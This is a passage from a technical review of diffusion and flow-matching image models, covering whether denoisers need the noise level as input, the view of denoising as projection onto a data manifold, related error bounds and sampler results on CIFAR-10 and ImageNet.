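Sun and colleagues calculate the size of the discrepancy for flow matching. If the image x is known, the velocity is (z − x)/t, so a relative error of 1/√(2d) in t changes the velocity by the same fraction of its length. That length is about √(d(1 + m)), where m is the mean squared pixel value, so the squared error is about (1 + m)/2. The error therefore stays the same size as d grows, while the velocity gets longer.

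For CIFAR-10 this predicts a squared error of 0.63. Sun and colleagues calculated the error by treating the 50,000 training images as the only possible ones, and got about 0.56 for t between 0.1 and 0.7. At t = 0.9, where many images are compatible with z, the squared error was 1.8. The squared length of the velocity was between 3,300 and 4,000, so for most of the process an ideal blind network is off by about 1% of the velocity's length. But a sampler takes dozens or hundreds of steps, each starting from the output of the last, so these errors can accumulate.

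### Removing the noise level from existing models

To see what happens over a whole run, Sun and colleagues trained several well-known models on CIFAR-10 with and without the noise level as an input. They tuned the settings for the noise-aware models and reused them for the others, so the comparison if anything favours the noise-aware models.

iDDPM and DDIM usually predict the noise ε, while EDM predicts a mixture of image and noise whose proportions depend on the noise level. Some of the samplers are deterministic, so the starting noise fixes the final picture, while others add fresh random noise at every step. The table gives the FID scores.

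| Model | Sampler | Steps or network calls | FID with noise level | FID without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | deterministic (Euler) | 100 | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| Flow matching | deterministic (Heun) | 99 | 2.87 | 2.63 |
| Flow matching | deterministic (RK45) | about 127 | 2.53 | 2.63 |
| EDM | deterministic (Heun) | 35 | 1.99 | 3.36 |
| uEDM | deterministic (Heun) | 35 | 2.04 | 2.23 |
| iDDPM, predicting noise | random | 500 | 3.13 | 5.51 |
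| iDDPM, predicting the image | random | 500 | 5.64 | 6.33 |
| DDIM | deterministic | 100 | 3.99 | 40.90 |
| DDIM | random | 100 | 8.07 | 10.85 |
| DDIM | random | 1,000 | 3.18 | 5.41 |

Most of the models get somewhat worse without the noise level as input, but only deterministic DDIM fails badly. Its images still have recognisable shapes, but they are either noisy or over-saturated.

Without the noise level, flow matching improved with two of its three samplers, although its best score, 2.53, came from a model that was given the noise level. Sun and colleagues suggest that flow matching works well without it partly because the target, ε − x, is the same mixture at every noise level. Their own model, uEDM, applies a similar idea to EDM. EDM multiplies the network's output by a factor that depends on the noise level, and uEDM fixes that factor at 1. With this change, removing the noise level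 worsens the score by 0.19 instead of 1.37.

They also tried giving the main network a noise level estimated by a small second network. For iDDPM, EDM and flow matching, this worked about as well as giving it no noise level, so the explicit estimate was no more useful than the information the main network already extracts from its noisy input.

### How small errors add up

Sun and colleagues derive a bound on the total damage. Take two samplers that start from the same noise, one using the ideal noise-aware outputs and the other the ideal blind ones. Each step has the form

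z_next = κz + ηf,

plus fresh noise if the sampler is random, where f is the network's output and the schedule fixes κ and η. The distance e between the two samples then satisfies

e_next ≤ (κ + |η|L)·e + |η|δ.

Here δ bounds the difference between the blind and noise-aware outputs at that step, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the noise-aware output. The first term is the old error after magnification, and the last is the new error. Applying the inequality repeatedly bounds the distance between the two final images. For a finite dataset, the ideal outputs follow directly from the images, so calculating the bound doesn't require training a network.

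For 100 deterministic steps, the bound is orders of magnitude higher for DDIM than for flow matching, EDM or uEDM, partly because of the magnification factor κ. DDIM forms noisy images as z = ax + bε with a² + b² = 1, and under the schedule Sun and colleagues used, a is about 1/160 at the noisiest level. The sampler has to scale the image back up, so the κ factors multiply to about 160 over the whole run. In flow matching, an Euler step adds a multiple of the velocity to z, so κ is always 1.

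The bound guarantees almost nothing, because it ranges from about a hundred to a million, while a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28. It is this large partly because it adds up errors as if later steps never shrank them. For example, when only one image is possible, a flow matching step of size Δ multiplies the distance between two noise-aware samples by 1 − Δ/t, but the bound multiplies it by 1 + Δ/t.

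The calculated value is also not strictly a bound, because Sun and colleagues estimate L by nudging z in ten random directions. In 3,072 dimensions, a random nudge lies almost entirely outside the directions in which images vary, and the output may be more sensitive to nudges along the directions it misses. The calculation is more useful for ranking models. Without the last ten steps, where the bound behaves worst, it comes to about 10 for flow matching and uEDM, 140 for EDM and over 100,000 for DDIM. This matches the order in which the models get worse when they are not told the noise level, though four models is a small sample.

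### Separate shells and amplified errors

In *The Geometry of Noise*, Sahraee-Ardakan, Delbracio and Milanfar offer a geometric explanation of why blind models work and when they don't. They describe two mechanisms for identifying the noise level.

The first is the separation of shells, which also makes it possible to estimate σ from the distance between z and the data. With 3,042 residual dimensions, that distance is 27.6 ± 0.35 for σ = 0.50 and 30.3 ± 0.39 for σ = 0.55, so samples from the two levels are unlikely to be confused. The distances for σ = 0.500 and σ = 0.501 overlap almost completely, but confusing those two levels does little harm.

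The second mechanism works close to the data, even when d is small. As the distance r from z to the data shrinks to zero, so do the plausible noise levels. The paper proves this for data on a smooth surface with more than two residual dimensions, and for a finite set of points in more than two dimensions. The plausible values of σ are proportional to r, so the absolute uncertainty vanishes, but the relative uncertainty stays at about 1/√(2(d − k)) however close z gets. Any output that involves dividing by σ therefore keeps its relative error.

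The paper also explains how a blind network's output can stay finite near the data. If we mix the noisy data from all noise levels into one distribution, its density becomes infinite at the clean data, and so does the slope of the log-density, called the score. But the network does not learn the score directly. A denoiser's correction, for example, is σ² times the score, and σ² vanishes fast enough to cancel the score's growth.

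Sahraee-Ardakan, Delbracio and Milanfar write the sampler's speed as μ(t)z + ν(t)f(z). The schedule fixes both coefficients, and ν, the *gain*, multiplies any error in the network's output f(z). The gain is 1 for velocity prediction. For noise prediction, they argue, it grows without limit near the data and amplifies the error from not knowing σ. The gain grows even faster for clean-image prediction, but with a finite dataset the error vanishes faster still, because near one image all the others become implausible as the clean image. They conclude that noise prediction "structurally fails" in blind models.

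Their clearest experiment uses points on concentric circles in a plane, which they place in a space of d dimensions.

| d | Directions outside the plane | Relative error of σ estimated from them | Blind flow matching | Blind noise prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | no estimate | diffuse | diffuse |
| 8 | 6 | 29% | clean circles | rings with scatter |
| 32 | 30 | 13% | clean circles | rings with scatter |
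| 128 | 126 | 6% | clean circles | clean circles |

The data are the same in every row, so the improvement comes from the extra directions, which contain only noise. This supports the first mechanism. Noise prediction needs more of these directions than velocity prediction does, but it works once there are enough.

### Does noise prediction have to fail?

The paper's appendix does not support the claim that errors grow without limit near the data for noise prediction but not for velocity prediction. Under flow matching's schedule, the gain it derives for noise prediction tends to 1 near the data, the same as for velocity. Close to an image x, the velocity is (z − x)/t, and the noise is (z − x)/t + x. These differ by a constant, so not knowing t causes the same error in both:

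‖z − x‖ · |E[1/t | z] − 1/t|.

For a typical noisy sample, ‖z − x‖ is proportional to t, so the product stays finite in both cases. According to the appendix, however, it diverges for noise prediction because of the 1/t.

The noisy end of the schedule is a more likely cause. A deterministic DDIM step changes z/a by the predicted noise times the change in b/a, which falls from about 160 to 0 over the run. A flow matching step changes z by the predicted velocity times the change in t, which falls from 1 to 0. If nothing later corrects it, a constant error in the network's output moves the final image about 160 times as far in DDIM as in flow matching. This fits Sun's bound for DDIM, which stays above 100,000 even without the steps nearest the data.

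A dataset with one image shows why later steps may fail to correct the error. If the image is at the origin, then z = σε. A network that is told σ predicts z/σ, while one that isn't has to infer σ from the length of z. If all noise levels are equally likely beforehand, the second network's prediction has the same length for every z, about √(d − 1.5), or 55.4.

Suppose the starting noise ε is slightly long, at 56.1. The noise-aware sampler removes 56.1 for each unit by which σ falls and lands on the image. The blind sampler removes only 55.4 per unit, so it stops short of the image by 0.7 times the starting σ. If it starts at σ = 1, as flow matching in effect does here, the error is 0.013 per colour value, which is invisible. If it starts at σ = 80, the error is 56, twice the length of a typical image. When the starting noise is slightly short, the sampler overshoots instead. DDIM's actual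 errors will be smaller than this suggests, because at its noisiest levels z is almost pure noise and so easy to predict, but one would still expect noisy pictures when it stops short and over-saturated ones when it overshoots.

Random samplers largely avoid the problem. Blind DDIM reaches an FID of 5.41 with 1,000 random steps, and blind iDDPM reaches 5.51 with 500, although both predict noise. Sun and colleagues also increased the fresh noise in stages from none to the full amount, using a second noise schedule and 500 steps. The blind model's FID fell from 34.56 to 30.34, 21.33, 12.47, 7.53 and finally 5.51. The researchers suggest that a deterministic sampler's errors all point in the same direction, while independent noise lets them cancel. Near-orthogonality probably helps too, because fresh noise is almost perpendicular to an error left over from earlier steps, so the error hardly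 affects the length from which the network infers σ.

These results show that noise prediction does not always fail in blind models. *The Geometry of Noise* cites Sun's result of 40.90 for deterministic DDIM as confirmation of its theory, but its table leaves out the results with random steps. In its own experiments on CIFAR-10 and two other small image datasets, blind noise prediction produced incoherent pictures, while blind flow matching produced sharp ones. But blind noise prediction may simply take longer to learn, and these models trained for only 10,000 steps of 128 images, or 1.28 million images in total, while Sun's DDIM and iDDPM models trained on 100 million.

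The prediction target matters even with random steps. Hiding the noise level worsens iDDPM's FID by 2.38 points when it predicts the noise and by 0.69 when it predicts the image, though the image-predicting version has a worse FID to begin with. The paper's closing statement that velocity prediction is "mathematically necessary" is too strong, since by its own analysis, predicting the clean image is also stable.

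### Letting the correction set the pace

The blind samplers above still follow a fixed schedule, even though their networks don't receive it. Kadkhodaie and colleagues study one that has no schedule of noise levels. Instead, it computes σ̂ = ‖D(z) − z‖/√d from the blind denoiser's correction at every step. It then moves a fraction h of the way towards D(z) and adds some fresh noise in proportion to σ̂:

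z_next = z + h(D(z) − z) + σ̂√(2hβ)·ξ,

where ξ is a standard Gaussian vector and β sets the amount of randomness. It stops when σ̂ falls below a chosen minimum.

With h = 0.05 and β = 0.3, a step removes 5% of the noise and adds new noise of 0.17σ̂. The new noise is nearly perpendicular to the old, so their squared sizes add, and the noise level becomes √(0.95² + 0.17²), or about 0.97, times what it was. In the one-image example, D(z) is the image itself, so without fresh noise each step removes a fixed share of the remaining distance to the image, and an unusual starting length has no lasting effect.

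The paper's theory does not require the data to lie in a flat subspace. It measures the data's complexity by K = 1 + log N, where N is the number of small balls needed to cover the data. (The paper writes K as k and calls it the intrinsic dimension.) For data that fill a bounded part of a k-dimensional subspace, K is roughly k times the logarithm of the ratio of the data's diameter to the balls' radius.

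Kadkhodaie and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the plausible values of 1/σ² given z lie close to the true one. The mean squared relative error is at most of order

1/d + K²/d².

The first term is the familiar fluctuation in the length of the noise, and the second reflects uncertainty about the image underneath.

They then bound how far the distribution of generated samples is from the data distribution with a little noise added. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Apart from an unspecified constant and errors from taking finite steps, the bound has three terms. The first comes from starting with pure noise and shrinks as the starting noise level grows. The second is the network's training error. The third is the cost of blindness,

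(K³/d + K⁵/d²) · ∫ σ²/a dt,

where a is the rate at which the sampler adds noise. If K stays fixed while d grows, this cost tends to zero.

At realistic sizes, the third term is far from zero. Suppose d = 3,072, the data lie in a 30-dimensional subspace, and σ falls from 4 to 0.05, the range in the paper's experiments on photographs. With the recommended amount of randomness (β = 1/2), the integral is about 17.5. Even if K were only 30, the third term would be about 200, and the standard conversion from divergence to differences in probability gives no useful guarantee when the divergence is above 2. The proof requires very small balls, which raise K to about 460 and the third term to about 40 million. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require d to exceed ten billion. These figures ignore the unspecified constant, but it would have to be tiny for the bound to be useful. The result on the noise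 level is more useful, since K = 460 gives a relative error in σ of about 8%, again up to a constant.

The theorem explains why blind sampling should work when d is large enough, but it does not show that 3,072 is large enough. The evidence for that comes from experiments. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained blind and noise-aware versions of a network with 13 million parameters on 80 by 80 photographs of faces and bedrooms, and the two versions removed noise equally well.

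They also found that the actual noise level in ordinary samplers differs from the scheduled one. They used a separate network to measure the noise in the images as a noise-aware model sampled under two fixed schedules. In both, the images became clean faster than the schedule assumed, so the model received noise levels that were too high. A denoiser that receives too high a level removes detail along with the noise, and the resulting pictures looked blurred. The measured noise level in the blind sampler closely followed the theoretical prediction, and they judged its pictures better by eye.

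This supports measuring the noise level during sampling rather than leaving it out of the network. The two models used different samplers, and a network that is told the noise level could also be given the measured value. The paper's settings are also uncertain. It reports about 1,000 steps for h = 0.05 and β = 0.3, but its formula gives about 125.

### Larger blind models

*Equilibrium Matching* (Wang and Du, 2025) reports the best result so far for a large blind model. It multiplies flow matching's target by a factor that falls to zero at the clean data, so an ideal network outputs zero on a clean image. In the simplest version the factor is t, so the target becomes t(ε − x) = z − x. The average of this target given z is z − D(z), the negative of a blind denoiser's correction.

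To generate an image, the sampler repeatedly subtracts a multiple of the network's output, as in gradient descent. With the factor t, this is the same step that Kadkhodaie and colleagues use, but without adding fresh noise. The sampler can stop when the output becomes small, which cut network evaluations by up to 60% at similar quality. It also works with a wide range of step sizes, whereas flow matching works properly with only one, because its steps must add up to exactly the distance from noise to image.

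On ImageNet photographs at 256 by 256 pixels, the model reached an FID of 1.90, compared with 2.06 for a noise-aware flow matching model with the same transformer design. The flow matching model was slightly ahead on two other quality measures. The result shows that blind models can compete at this scale, but it doesn't isolate the effect of blindness, since the target and the sampler also changed.

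Wang and Du motivate the new target by citing Sun and colleagues for the claim that simply removing the noise level makes generation worse. This was true of most of the models Sun and colleagues tested, but the exception was flow matching, which is the model Wang and Du start from.

Chávez (2026), in *On the Asymptotic Redundancy of Timestep Conditioning in Diffusion Models*, proves that the per-coordinate advantage of knowing the noise level vanishes as d grows if all clean images have nearly the same length for their dimension. The proof does not assume low-dimensional data, but differences in contrast violate the condition on length, and Chávez acknowledges that it may fail for natural images. In his experiments on CIFAR-10, removing the noise level improved the FID of a small transformer from 51.32 to 34.74 and that of a convolutional network from 52.67 to 41.18. On face images, the transformer's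 score hardly changed and the convolutional network's improved. All these scores are far worse than published ones for the same datasets, and Chávez calls the comparison inconclusive.

Chávez also questions whether theories that assume low-dimensional data apply to models that work on an autoencoder's latents, because the encoding may change the data's geometry. Many large image models work this way. Supplying the noise level is still standard practice. *Back to Basics* (2025) simplifies the usual design in other ways but still gives its transformer the noise level as an input, even though Kaiming He co-wrote both that paper and Sun's.

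## Denoising as projection onto the data

At each step, a sampler moves the noisy image z towards D(z), the average of the clean images that could have produced it. If the data form a low-dimensional surface, D(z) is often close to the point on the surface nearest to z, called the projection of z. Sampling then reduces the distance to a surface, a kind of geometric procedure mathematicians have long studied.

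### Tangent and normal noise

Suppose we add noise σε to a clean image x on a k-dimensional surface. Close to x, the surface is nearly flat. The k directions along it form the *tangent space* at x, and the other d − k directions are *normal* (perpendicular) to it. The tangent space depends on x but not on the noise, so the rule for fixed subspaces applies. The tangent part of the noise has length about σ√k, and the normal part about σ√(d − k). With k = 30 and d = 3,072, these lengths are about 5.5σ and 55.2σ.

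If the surface is flat, projection removes the part of the noise normal to the surface and leaves the tangent part. The noisy image is σ√(d − k) from the surface, which is about σ√d, and its projection misses x by σ√k. This error is √(k/(d − k)) of the distance to the surface, which is close to √(k/d), or about 10% here. The remaining tangent noise turns x into a slightly different plausible image, and only knowledge of which images are more common can help undo that.

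### Reach

A point can have more than one closest point on a curved surface. The centre of a circle, for example, is equally far from every point on the circle. The *reach* of a set is the largest distance r such that every point less than r from the set has exactly one closest point in it. A circle of radius R has reach R, and a set of two points has a reach of half the distance between them. A surface has a small reach if it bends sharply or if two of its parts pass close to each other.

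A classical theorem of Herbert Federer states that a purely normal displacement from x projects back to exactly x, provided it is shorter than the reach. The normal part of the noise is about σ√d long, so the argument needs σ√d to be below the reach. The tangent part then moves the projection by at most about

σ√k · reach/(reach − σ√d).

If σ√d is half the reach, the second factor is 2, so the bound on the error is twice its value in the flat case. If σ√d is nine tenths of the reach, the factor is 10, and the bound is about as large as the distance.

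The condition is sufficient, but it can be far too strict. For a circle of radius 10 in 3,072 dimensions, it allows noise levels only up to 10/55.4, or 0.18. Only two of the 3,072 directions lie in the plane of the circle. Noise in the others adds the same amount to the squared distance from every point on the circle, so it doesn't affect which point is closest. At σ = 1, the noisy point is about 55 away from the circle, more than five times the reach, but its projection is still only about 1 away from the original point. The condition is so strict because the theorem must also hold for noise that points straight at the centre, which random noise in many dimensions almost never does.

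Azangulov, Rousseau and Deligiannidis (2024), in *Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis in High-Dimensions*, prove a similar result for smooth surfaces in general. How precisely the score points at the original clean image depends on k but not on d.

### Sampling as gradient descent

The idea that denoisers approximate projection is older than modern diffusion models, but Permenter and Yuan (2023), in *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective*, were the first to build an analysis of diffusion sampling on it. They write dist(z) for the distance from z to the data and P(z) for the projection, and they assume that

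‖D(z) − P(z)‖ ≤ η·dist(z)

whenever σ√d is within a factor ν of dist(z). This is a *relative-error model*, because the permitted error grows with the distance. The tangent and normal split justifies it for weak noise.

Strong noise needs a separate argument. D(z) is an average of data points, so it can't be further from P(z) than the diameter of the dataset. When z is much further than that from the data, the error is a small fraction of z's distance from the data. If colour values run from −1 to 1, no two CIFAR-10 images can be more than 111 apart. The usual DDIM schedule starts at σ = 157, where z is about σ√d ≈ 8,700 from the data, so the relative error is at most 1.3%. The bound reaches 10% at σ = 20 and is useless by σ = 2.

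Between the two regimes, Permenter and Yuan rely mainly on measurement. They computed the ideal denoiser for the CIFAR-10 training set and followed 10,000 DDIM runs, in which the relative error stayed below about 0.1. High dimension helps here too. If the closest training image is at distance σ√d, one that is 1% further away gets tens of trillions of times less weight in the average.

That test used a denoiser that can only return mixtures of training images. The evidence for trained networks is less direct because nobody knows the true surface. If a network projects onto the data, its noise estimate should keep the same direction throughout a run. Over 1,000 runs of 50 steps, Permenter and Yuan found that the cosine between noise estimates was above 0.99 for more than 80% of pairs of steps, and about 0.85 between the first step and the last. Some of this agreement would occur with any reasonable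 estimate, since at high noise levels z is almost all noise and the estimate points along z.

Their main theorem concerns deterministic DDIM. In coordinates where z = x + σε, one step is

z_next = z − (1 − σ_next/σ)(z − D(z)).

This holds for any denoiser. If D(z) is the projection, then z − D(z) is the gradient of half the squared distance to the data, and DDIM is exactly gradient descent on that function with step size 1 − σ_next/σ. Lowering σ from 1 to 0.85 moves z 15% of the way to its closest data point. The distance falls from 55.4 to 47.1, which is σ√d at the new noise level, so if the distance equals σ√d at the start of a run, it does so at every later step.

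With an imperfect denoiser they can drift apart. For η = 0.1, the same step multiplies the true distance by anything between 0.835 and 0.865. A schedule is admissible if the accumulated mismatch cannot exceed the factor ν. For N equal steps this requires

1 − σ_next/σ ≤ c/(η + c), with c = 1 − ν^(−1/N).

Permenter and Yuan take η = 0.1, ν = 2 and N = 50, which requires σ_next/σ to be at least 0.88. They note that this is close to the 0.85 in their own sampler. But 0.85 is too low to meet the condition, because the mismatch could then reach a factor of 2.4.

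With these values, the theorem also admits no schedule of equal steps that lowers σ by more than a factor of 1,024, however many steps it has. Starting from σ = 40, the theorem guarantees only a final distance of about 4.3, or 0.08 per colour value, which would be visible as grain. Permenter and Yuan therefore end with a full step to D(z).

This geometry also leads to a faster sampler. The direction to the closest point does not change between z and its projection, so any difference between successive noise estimates must be error. The sampler replaces the current estimate with twice that estimate minus the previous one, which requires no extra network calls. The table gives FID scores on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of face photographs.

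| Steps | CIFAR-10, DDIM | CIFAR-10, new sampler | CelebA, DDIM | CelebA, new sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.20 | 12.57 | 32.21 | 10.76 |
| 10 | 16.86 | 3.79 | 18.08 | 4.41 |
| 20 | 8.28 | 3.32 | 11.81 | 3.19 |
| 50 | 4.81 | 3.41 | 7.39 | 3.04 |

Part of the gain comes from a schedule that lowers σ by a constant factor at each step. With 10 steps on CIFAR-10, the schedule alone brought the FID to 13.25 and the extrapolation alone to 8.30. In 2023 these were among the best scores for so few steps, though a rival sampler was already ahead on CelebA at 20 and 50 steps. The scores are weak evidence for the projection view, because standard multistep solvers for differential equations also extrapolate from earlier outputs, and the justification for doing so doesn't depend on the geometry. The sampler is now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have replaced its assumed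 error η with proved bounds and tried to fix the mismatch between distance and schedule.

### Error bounds since 2023

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising as Projection*, bound the difference between D(z) and P(z) for three kinds of data.

The first is Gaussian data in a flat subspace. The ideal denoiser removes the normal part completely and multiplies the component along a data direction of variance λ by λ/(λ + σ²). It is a projection followed by some shrinkage towards the mean. If all k variances are 1, the typical relative error works out as

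√(k/(d − k)) · σ/√(1 + σ²).

For k = 30 this is 1% at σ = 0.1 and 7% at σ = 1, and it never exceeds 9.9%. The shrinkage makes the denoiser better than projection at recovering x. At σ = 1 the projection misses x by about 5.5 and the denoiser by about 3.9.

For data that fill a bounded convex set, the error is at most Cσ at every point and every noise level. The constant C depends on k and on how unevenly the data fill the set, but not on d. Since the distance is about σ√d, the relative error shrinks as 1/√d. But images probably don't form a convex set, because the average of two photographs would then have to be a plausible photograph.

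The third case, a smooth curved surface, is the one relevant to the manifold hypothesis. The bound in this case is Cσ|log σ|, but it holds only within a tube around the surface. The tube is no wider than the reach, and narrower if the surface bends sharply. The noise level must also be below a threshold that the theorem doesn't specify. All three results assume an ideal denoiser.

*Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) shows why denoising approximates projection onto a curved surface. Near the surface, the log-density of the noisy data is −dist(z)²/(2σ²) plus a constant and terms that stay bounded as σ shrinks. The denoiser is z plus σ² times the gradient of this log-density. The squared-distance term contributes exactly P(z) − z, and the bounded terms, which reflect curvature and uneven density, contribute a correction of order σ². On a sufficiently smooth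 surface, the error therefore shrinks faster than the bound of Zhang and colleagues requires.

Samples can reach the data even when the denoiser is far from ideal. In *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis*, Alieva, Iyer and colleagues (2026) study a random sampler that lowers the noise by a constant factor at each step. They prove that the distance to the surface falls exponentially with the number of steps, even if the score is wrong by a fixed fraction of its length, for any fraction below 100%. If each step lowers σ by 15% and the score is off by 50%, the guaranteed decrease in distance is about 5% per step, up to an unspecified constant. Unlike Permenter and Yuan's theorem, theirs leaves no residual distance and doesn't require the distance to match the noise schedule.

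The result guarantees that the images are plausible but not that they appear in the right proportions, so a model could still produce far too many pictures of one kind. The assumption is also strict, because an error proportional to the true score must be zero wherever the true score is zero, and a trained network will not satisfy that exactly.

### When the distance and the schedule disagree

In practice, network errors and large steps can make a sample's true distance from the data differ from σ√d. The harm depends on how the network responds to this mismatch. In the earlier single-image example, the mismatch did no harm when each step covered a fixed share of the remaining distance, but when the noise estimate had a fixed length, the sample stopped short or overshot.

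*Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* analyses a worse case, in which the score reflects the actual noise level σ* while the schedule fixes the step size. A deterministic step then multiplies the displacement from the target by

1 − (σ² − σ_next²)/(2σ*²).

For a step from σ = 1 to 0.85, the sample overshoots if σ* is below 0.37, and if σ* is below 0.26 it ends up further away than it started.

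Abduweili, Yuan and colleagues (2024) observed in *Enhancing Sample Generation of Diffusion Models using Noise Level Correction* that the true distance falls faster than the schedule late in a run, the same direction of drift that Kadkhodaie and colleagues measured. To correct this, the 2024 paper adds a second network, about a tenth the size of the denoiser, that estimates the relative error in σ from the noisy image. In training, the added noise is 0.5 to 1.5 times as strong as the stated level, and the network learns to predict the discrepancy. During sampling, the corrected value replaces σ both as the denoiser's input and in the step size. For DDIM, the noise estimate is also rescaled to length √d.

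Another experiment used a simple lookup table, which applies the same correction to every sample at a given noise level. The results table gives FID scores for DDIM on CIFAR-10.

| Steps | Uncorrected | Lookup table | Correction network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.21 | 11.21 | 9.61 |
| 20 | 8.25 | 6.54 | 5.66 |
| 50 | 5.17 | 4.37 | 4.04 |
| 100 | 4.66 | 3.83 | 3.12 |
| 1,000 | 4.29 | 4.01 | 3.11 |

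With up to 50 steps, the lookup table achieves at least about two thirds of the improvement, so most of the benefit comes from what is in effect a better fixed schedule rather than from measuring each sample's distance. With 1,000 steps, the table achieves only a quarter. The gain also depends on the original sampler. EDM's more accurate Heun sampler improved only from 1.98 to 1.95 with 35 network calls. At 10 steps, Permenter and Yuan's extrapolation had already reached 3.79, though with a different schedule.

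Correcting each sample individually should matter more in image restoration, where a program repeatedly adjusts the sample to agree with a damaged photograph, which changes the sample's distance from the data. The corrections did vary more between samples there. For filling in regions of ImageNet photographs hidden by text, Abuduweili and colleagues improved an existing method's FID from 9.79 to 7.20, and a new method that alternates between the two projections reached 4.90.

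A sampler builds each new input from the model's own earlier predictions, whereas training inputs contain real images. *Correction Training for Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses this underlying cause more broadly by training a corrector network to bring the denoiser's predicted image closer to the true one. The method does not change the noise level.

### Guidance on a sphere

Guidance can also cause a mismatch. To make an image satisfy a condition without retraining the model, a program can define a loss that measures how badly D(z) violates the condition and move z down the loss gradient at every step. Small moves have little effect, but large ones push the sample to a distance that no longer fits the noise level.

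Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance with Spherical Gaussian Constraint for Conditional Diffusion*, fix the length of the move in advance. An ordinary random step lands at μ + sε, where μ is the mean that the model predicts and s is the level of the fresh noise. It therefore lands very close to a sphere of radius s√d around μ. Their method picks the point on this sphere that lowers the loss most, to a linear approximation:

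z_next = μ − s√d · g/‖g‖,

where g is the gradient of the loss. The guided move replaces the fresh noise and has the same length.

They tested this on 256 by 256 photographs of faces by adding it to Diffusion Posterior Sampling, a standard guidance method. The FID fell from 21.19 to 15.77 for filling in pictures with 92% of pixels missing, and from 44.05 to 28.22 for removing blur. The advantage was larger with fewer steps. With 20 steps, the filled-in pictures had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher is better) of 27.5 decibels instead of 12.1. Moving the standard method's result back onto the sphere was alone enough to allow steps 100 times larger without visible artefacts, which suggests that controlling the length accounts for much of the benefit.

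Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. It gives a lower bound on the error from evaluating the loss at the average image, and this bound grows with dimension. But it requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction. When pixels are missing, the loss is flat in the directions of those pixels, so the bound is zero.

A move on the sphere has the typical length of random noise, s√d, but a very untypical direction. These pictures have 196,608 colour values, so √d is about 443. Fresh noise has a component of only about s along the gradient, because the program computes the gradient before drawing the noise. The replacement has a component of 443s. This makes the guidance powerful but removes the randomness that makes samples differ, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge a loss of diversity. They reduce this loss by mixing in some random noise and rescaling the result to length s√d.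 Even if the gradient has a weight of only 0.1 in the mixture, the component along it is about 49s.

Two later papers modify this method. *One step further with Monte-Carlo sampler to guide diffusion better* (2026) sets the guidance vector's length to s√d times a factor below 1 that increases during the run. *DiffRGD* (2026) draws the radius at random from its true distribution, keeps it fixed, and adjusts the direction by gradient descent along the sphere. The random radius can make little difference, since it varies by only 0.16% for pictures of this size. The gradual descent is the bigger change, because it can stop before reaching the point of lowest loss.

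Zhang and colleagues rely on projection instead of a fixed length. They move z down the gradient and then apply the denoiser, which removes most of the movement away from the data. They prove that this behaves like projected gradient descent, a standard method for minimising a function under constraints. In their experiments, which included motion planning, it better balanced lowering the loss with staying on the data than adding the gradient after denoising did.

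### Averages and imperfect surfaces

A small relative error doesn't mean that D(z) looks like an image. At σ = 1, an error of 10% of the distance is 5.5, a fifth of the length of a typical CIFAR-10 image. At σ = 20, the same relative error is 111, as large as the greatest possible distance between two images. At high noise levels, the projection argument therefore supports the direction of the step, but we can infer almost nothing from it about the picture the denoiser returns.

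The circle of radius 10 shows the difference at intermediate noise. Suppose the data are spread evenly around it and σ = 10. The projection of a noisy point is on the circle, but the ideal denoiser averages over much of it and typically returns a point about 6.5 from the centre, where there are no data. The discrepancy of 3.5 is only 0.6% of the distance to the circle. For images, such an average is a blur. (With a finite training set and weak enough noise, the average instead settles on a single training image.)

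The average and the projection differ most sharply near points that are equally far from two parts of the data, where a small movement switches the closest point from one part to the other. The hardest part of Alieva and colleagues' proof was bounding the chance of landing near such points. In a two-dimensional experiment, samples that started near these points needed more steps to reach the data, and repeated runs from the same start ended far apart. This may matter in practice, because the first steps of a run pull every sample towards the centre of the data, which is often close to such a point.

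Real images vary somewhat in every direction, so the ideal denoiser stops projecting onto the low-dimensional surface when little noise remains. Helbling and colleagues found a residual variance of 0.0064 in CIFAR-10 (on a colour scale from 0 to 1). For Gaussian data with that residual variance, the ideal denoiser keeps a fraction 0.0064/(0.0064 + σ²) of the noisy image's component in each residual direction. This fraction is half at σ = 0.08 and 94% at σ = 0.02, so the last steps preserve most of the fine texture.

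Sometimes that small variation is noise in the training photographs. *MAD* (Elbrächter, Alberti and Santacesaria, 2025) uses an existing model's score but modifies the sampler to remove small variations and leave large ones mostly unchanged. The result is closer to a true projection, but the method distinguishes noise from content by size, so it would also remove real texture with equally small variance.

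## Predicting the clean image or the noise

All the samplers above need the clean-image estimate D(z), but a network can output the noise ε or the velocity v = ε − x instead. Because z = (1 − t)x + tε, any one of the three, together with z and t, determines the other two.

| Network output | Clean image | Noise | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image x̂ | x̂ | (z − (1 − t)x̂)/t | (z − x̂)/t |
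| Noise ε̂ | (z − tε̂)/(1 − t) | ε̂ | (ε̂ − z)/(1 − t) |
| Velocity v̂ | z − tv̂ | z + (1 − t)v̂ | v̂ |

The loss can be chosen separately from the output, since a program can convert the output before measuring its error. For example, a network that outputs clean images can train on the squared error in the velocity, ‖x̂ − x‖²/t², which is the squared error in the image with extra weight on low noise levels. A network of unlimited capacity would learn the same denoiser with all nine combinations of the three outputs and three losses, but real networks can do very well with one output and fail with another.

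### What the network has to carry

Suppose the data lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace. In the residual directions z = tε, so the ideal clean-image output there is zero, while the ideal noise and velocity outputs are both z/t. A network that predicts noise or velocity can easily divide by t, but it also has to carry d − k separate random numbers from its input to its output, which is harder. With d = 3,072 and k = 30, a clean-image network can discard 3,042 such numbers.

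A network's width is the number of values that each layer passes to the next. If the last layer is linear and receives w values, the network's outputs all lie in a flat region of at most w dimensions. Standard noise has variance 1 in every direction, so a noise or velocity network has a squared error of at least d − k − w, however long it trains. With 512 dimensions, two-dimensional data and a width of 256, this minimum is 254, about half the squared length of the noise. A clean-image network needs only two of its 256 values for the output.

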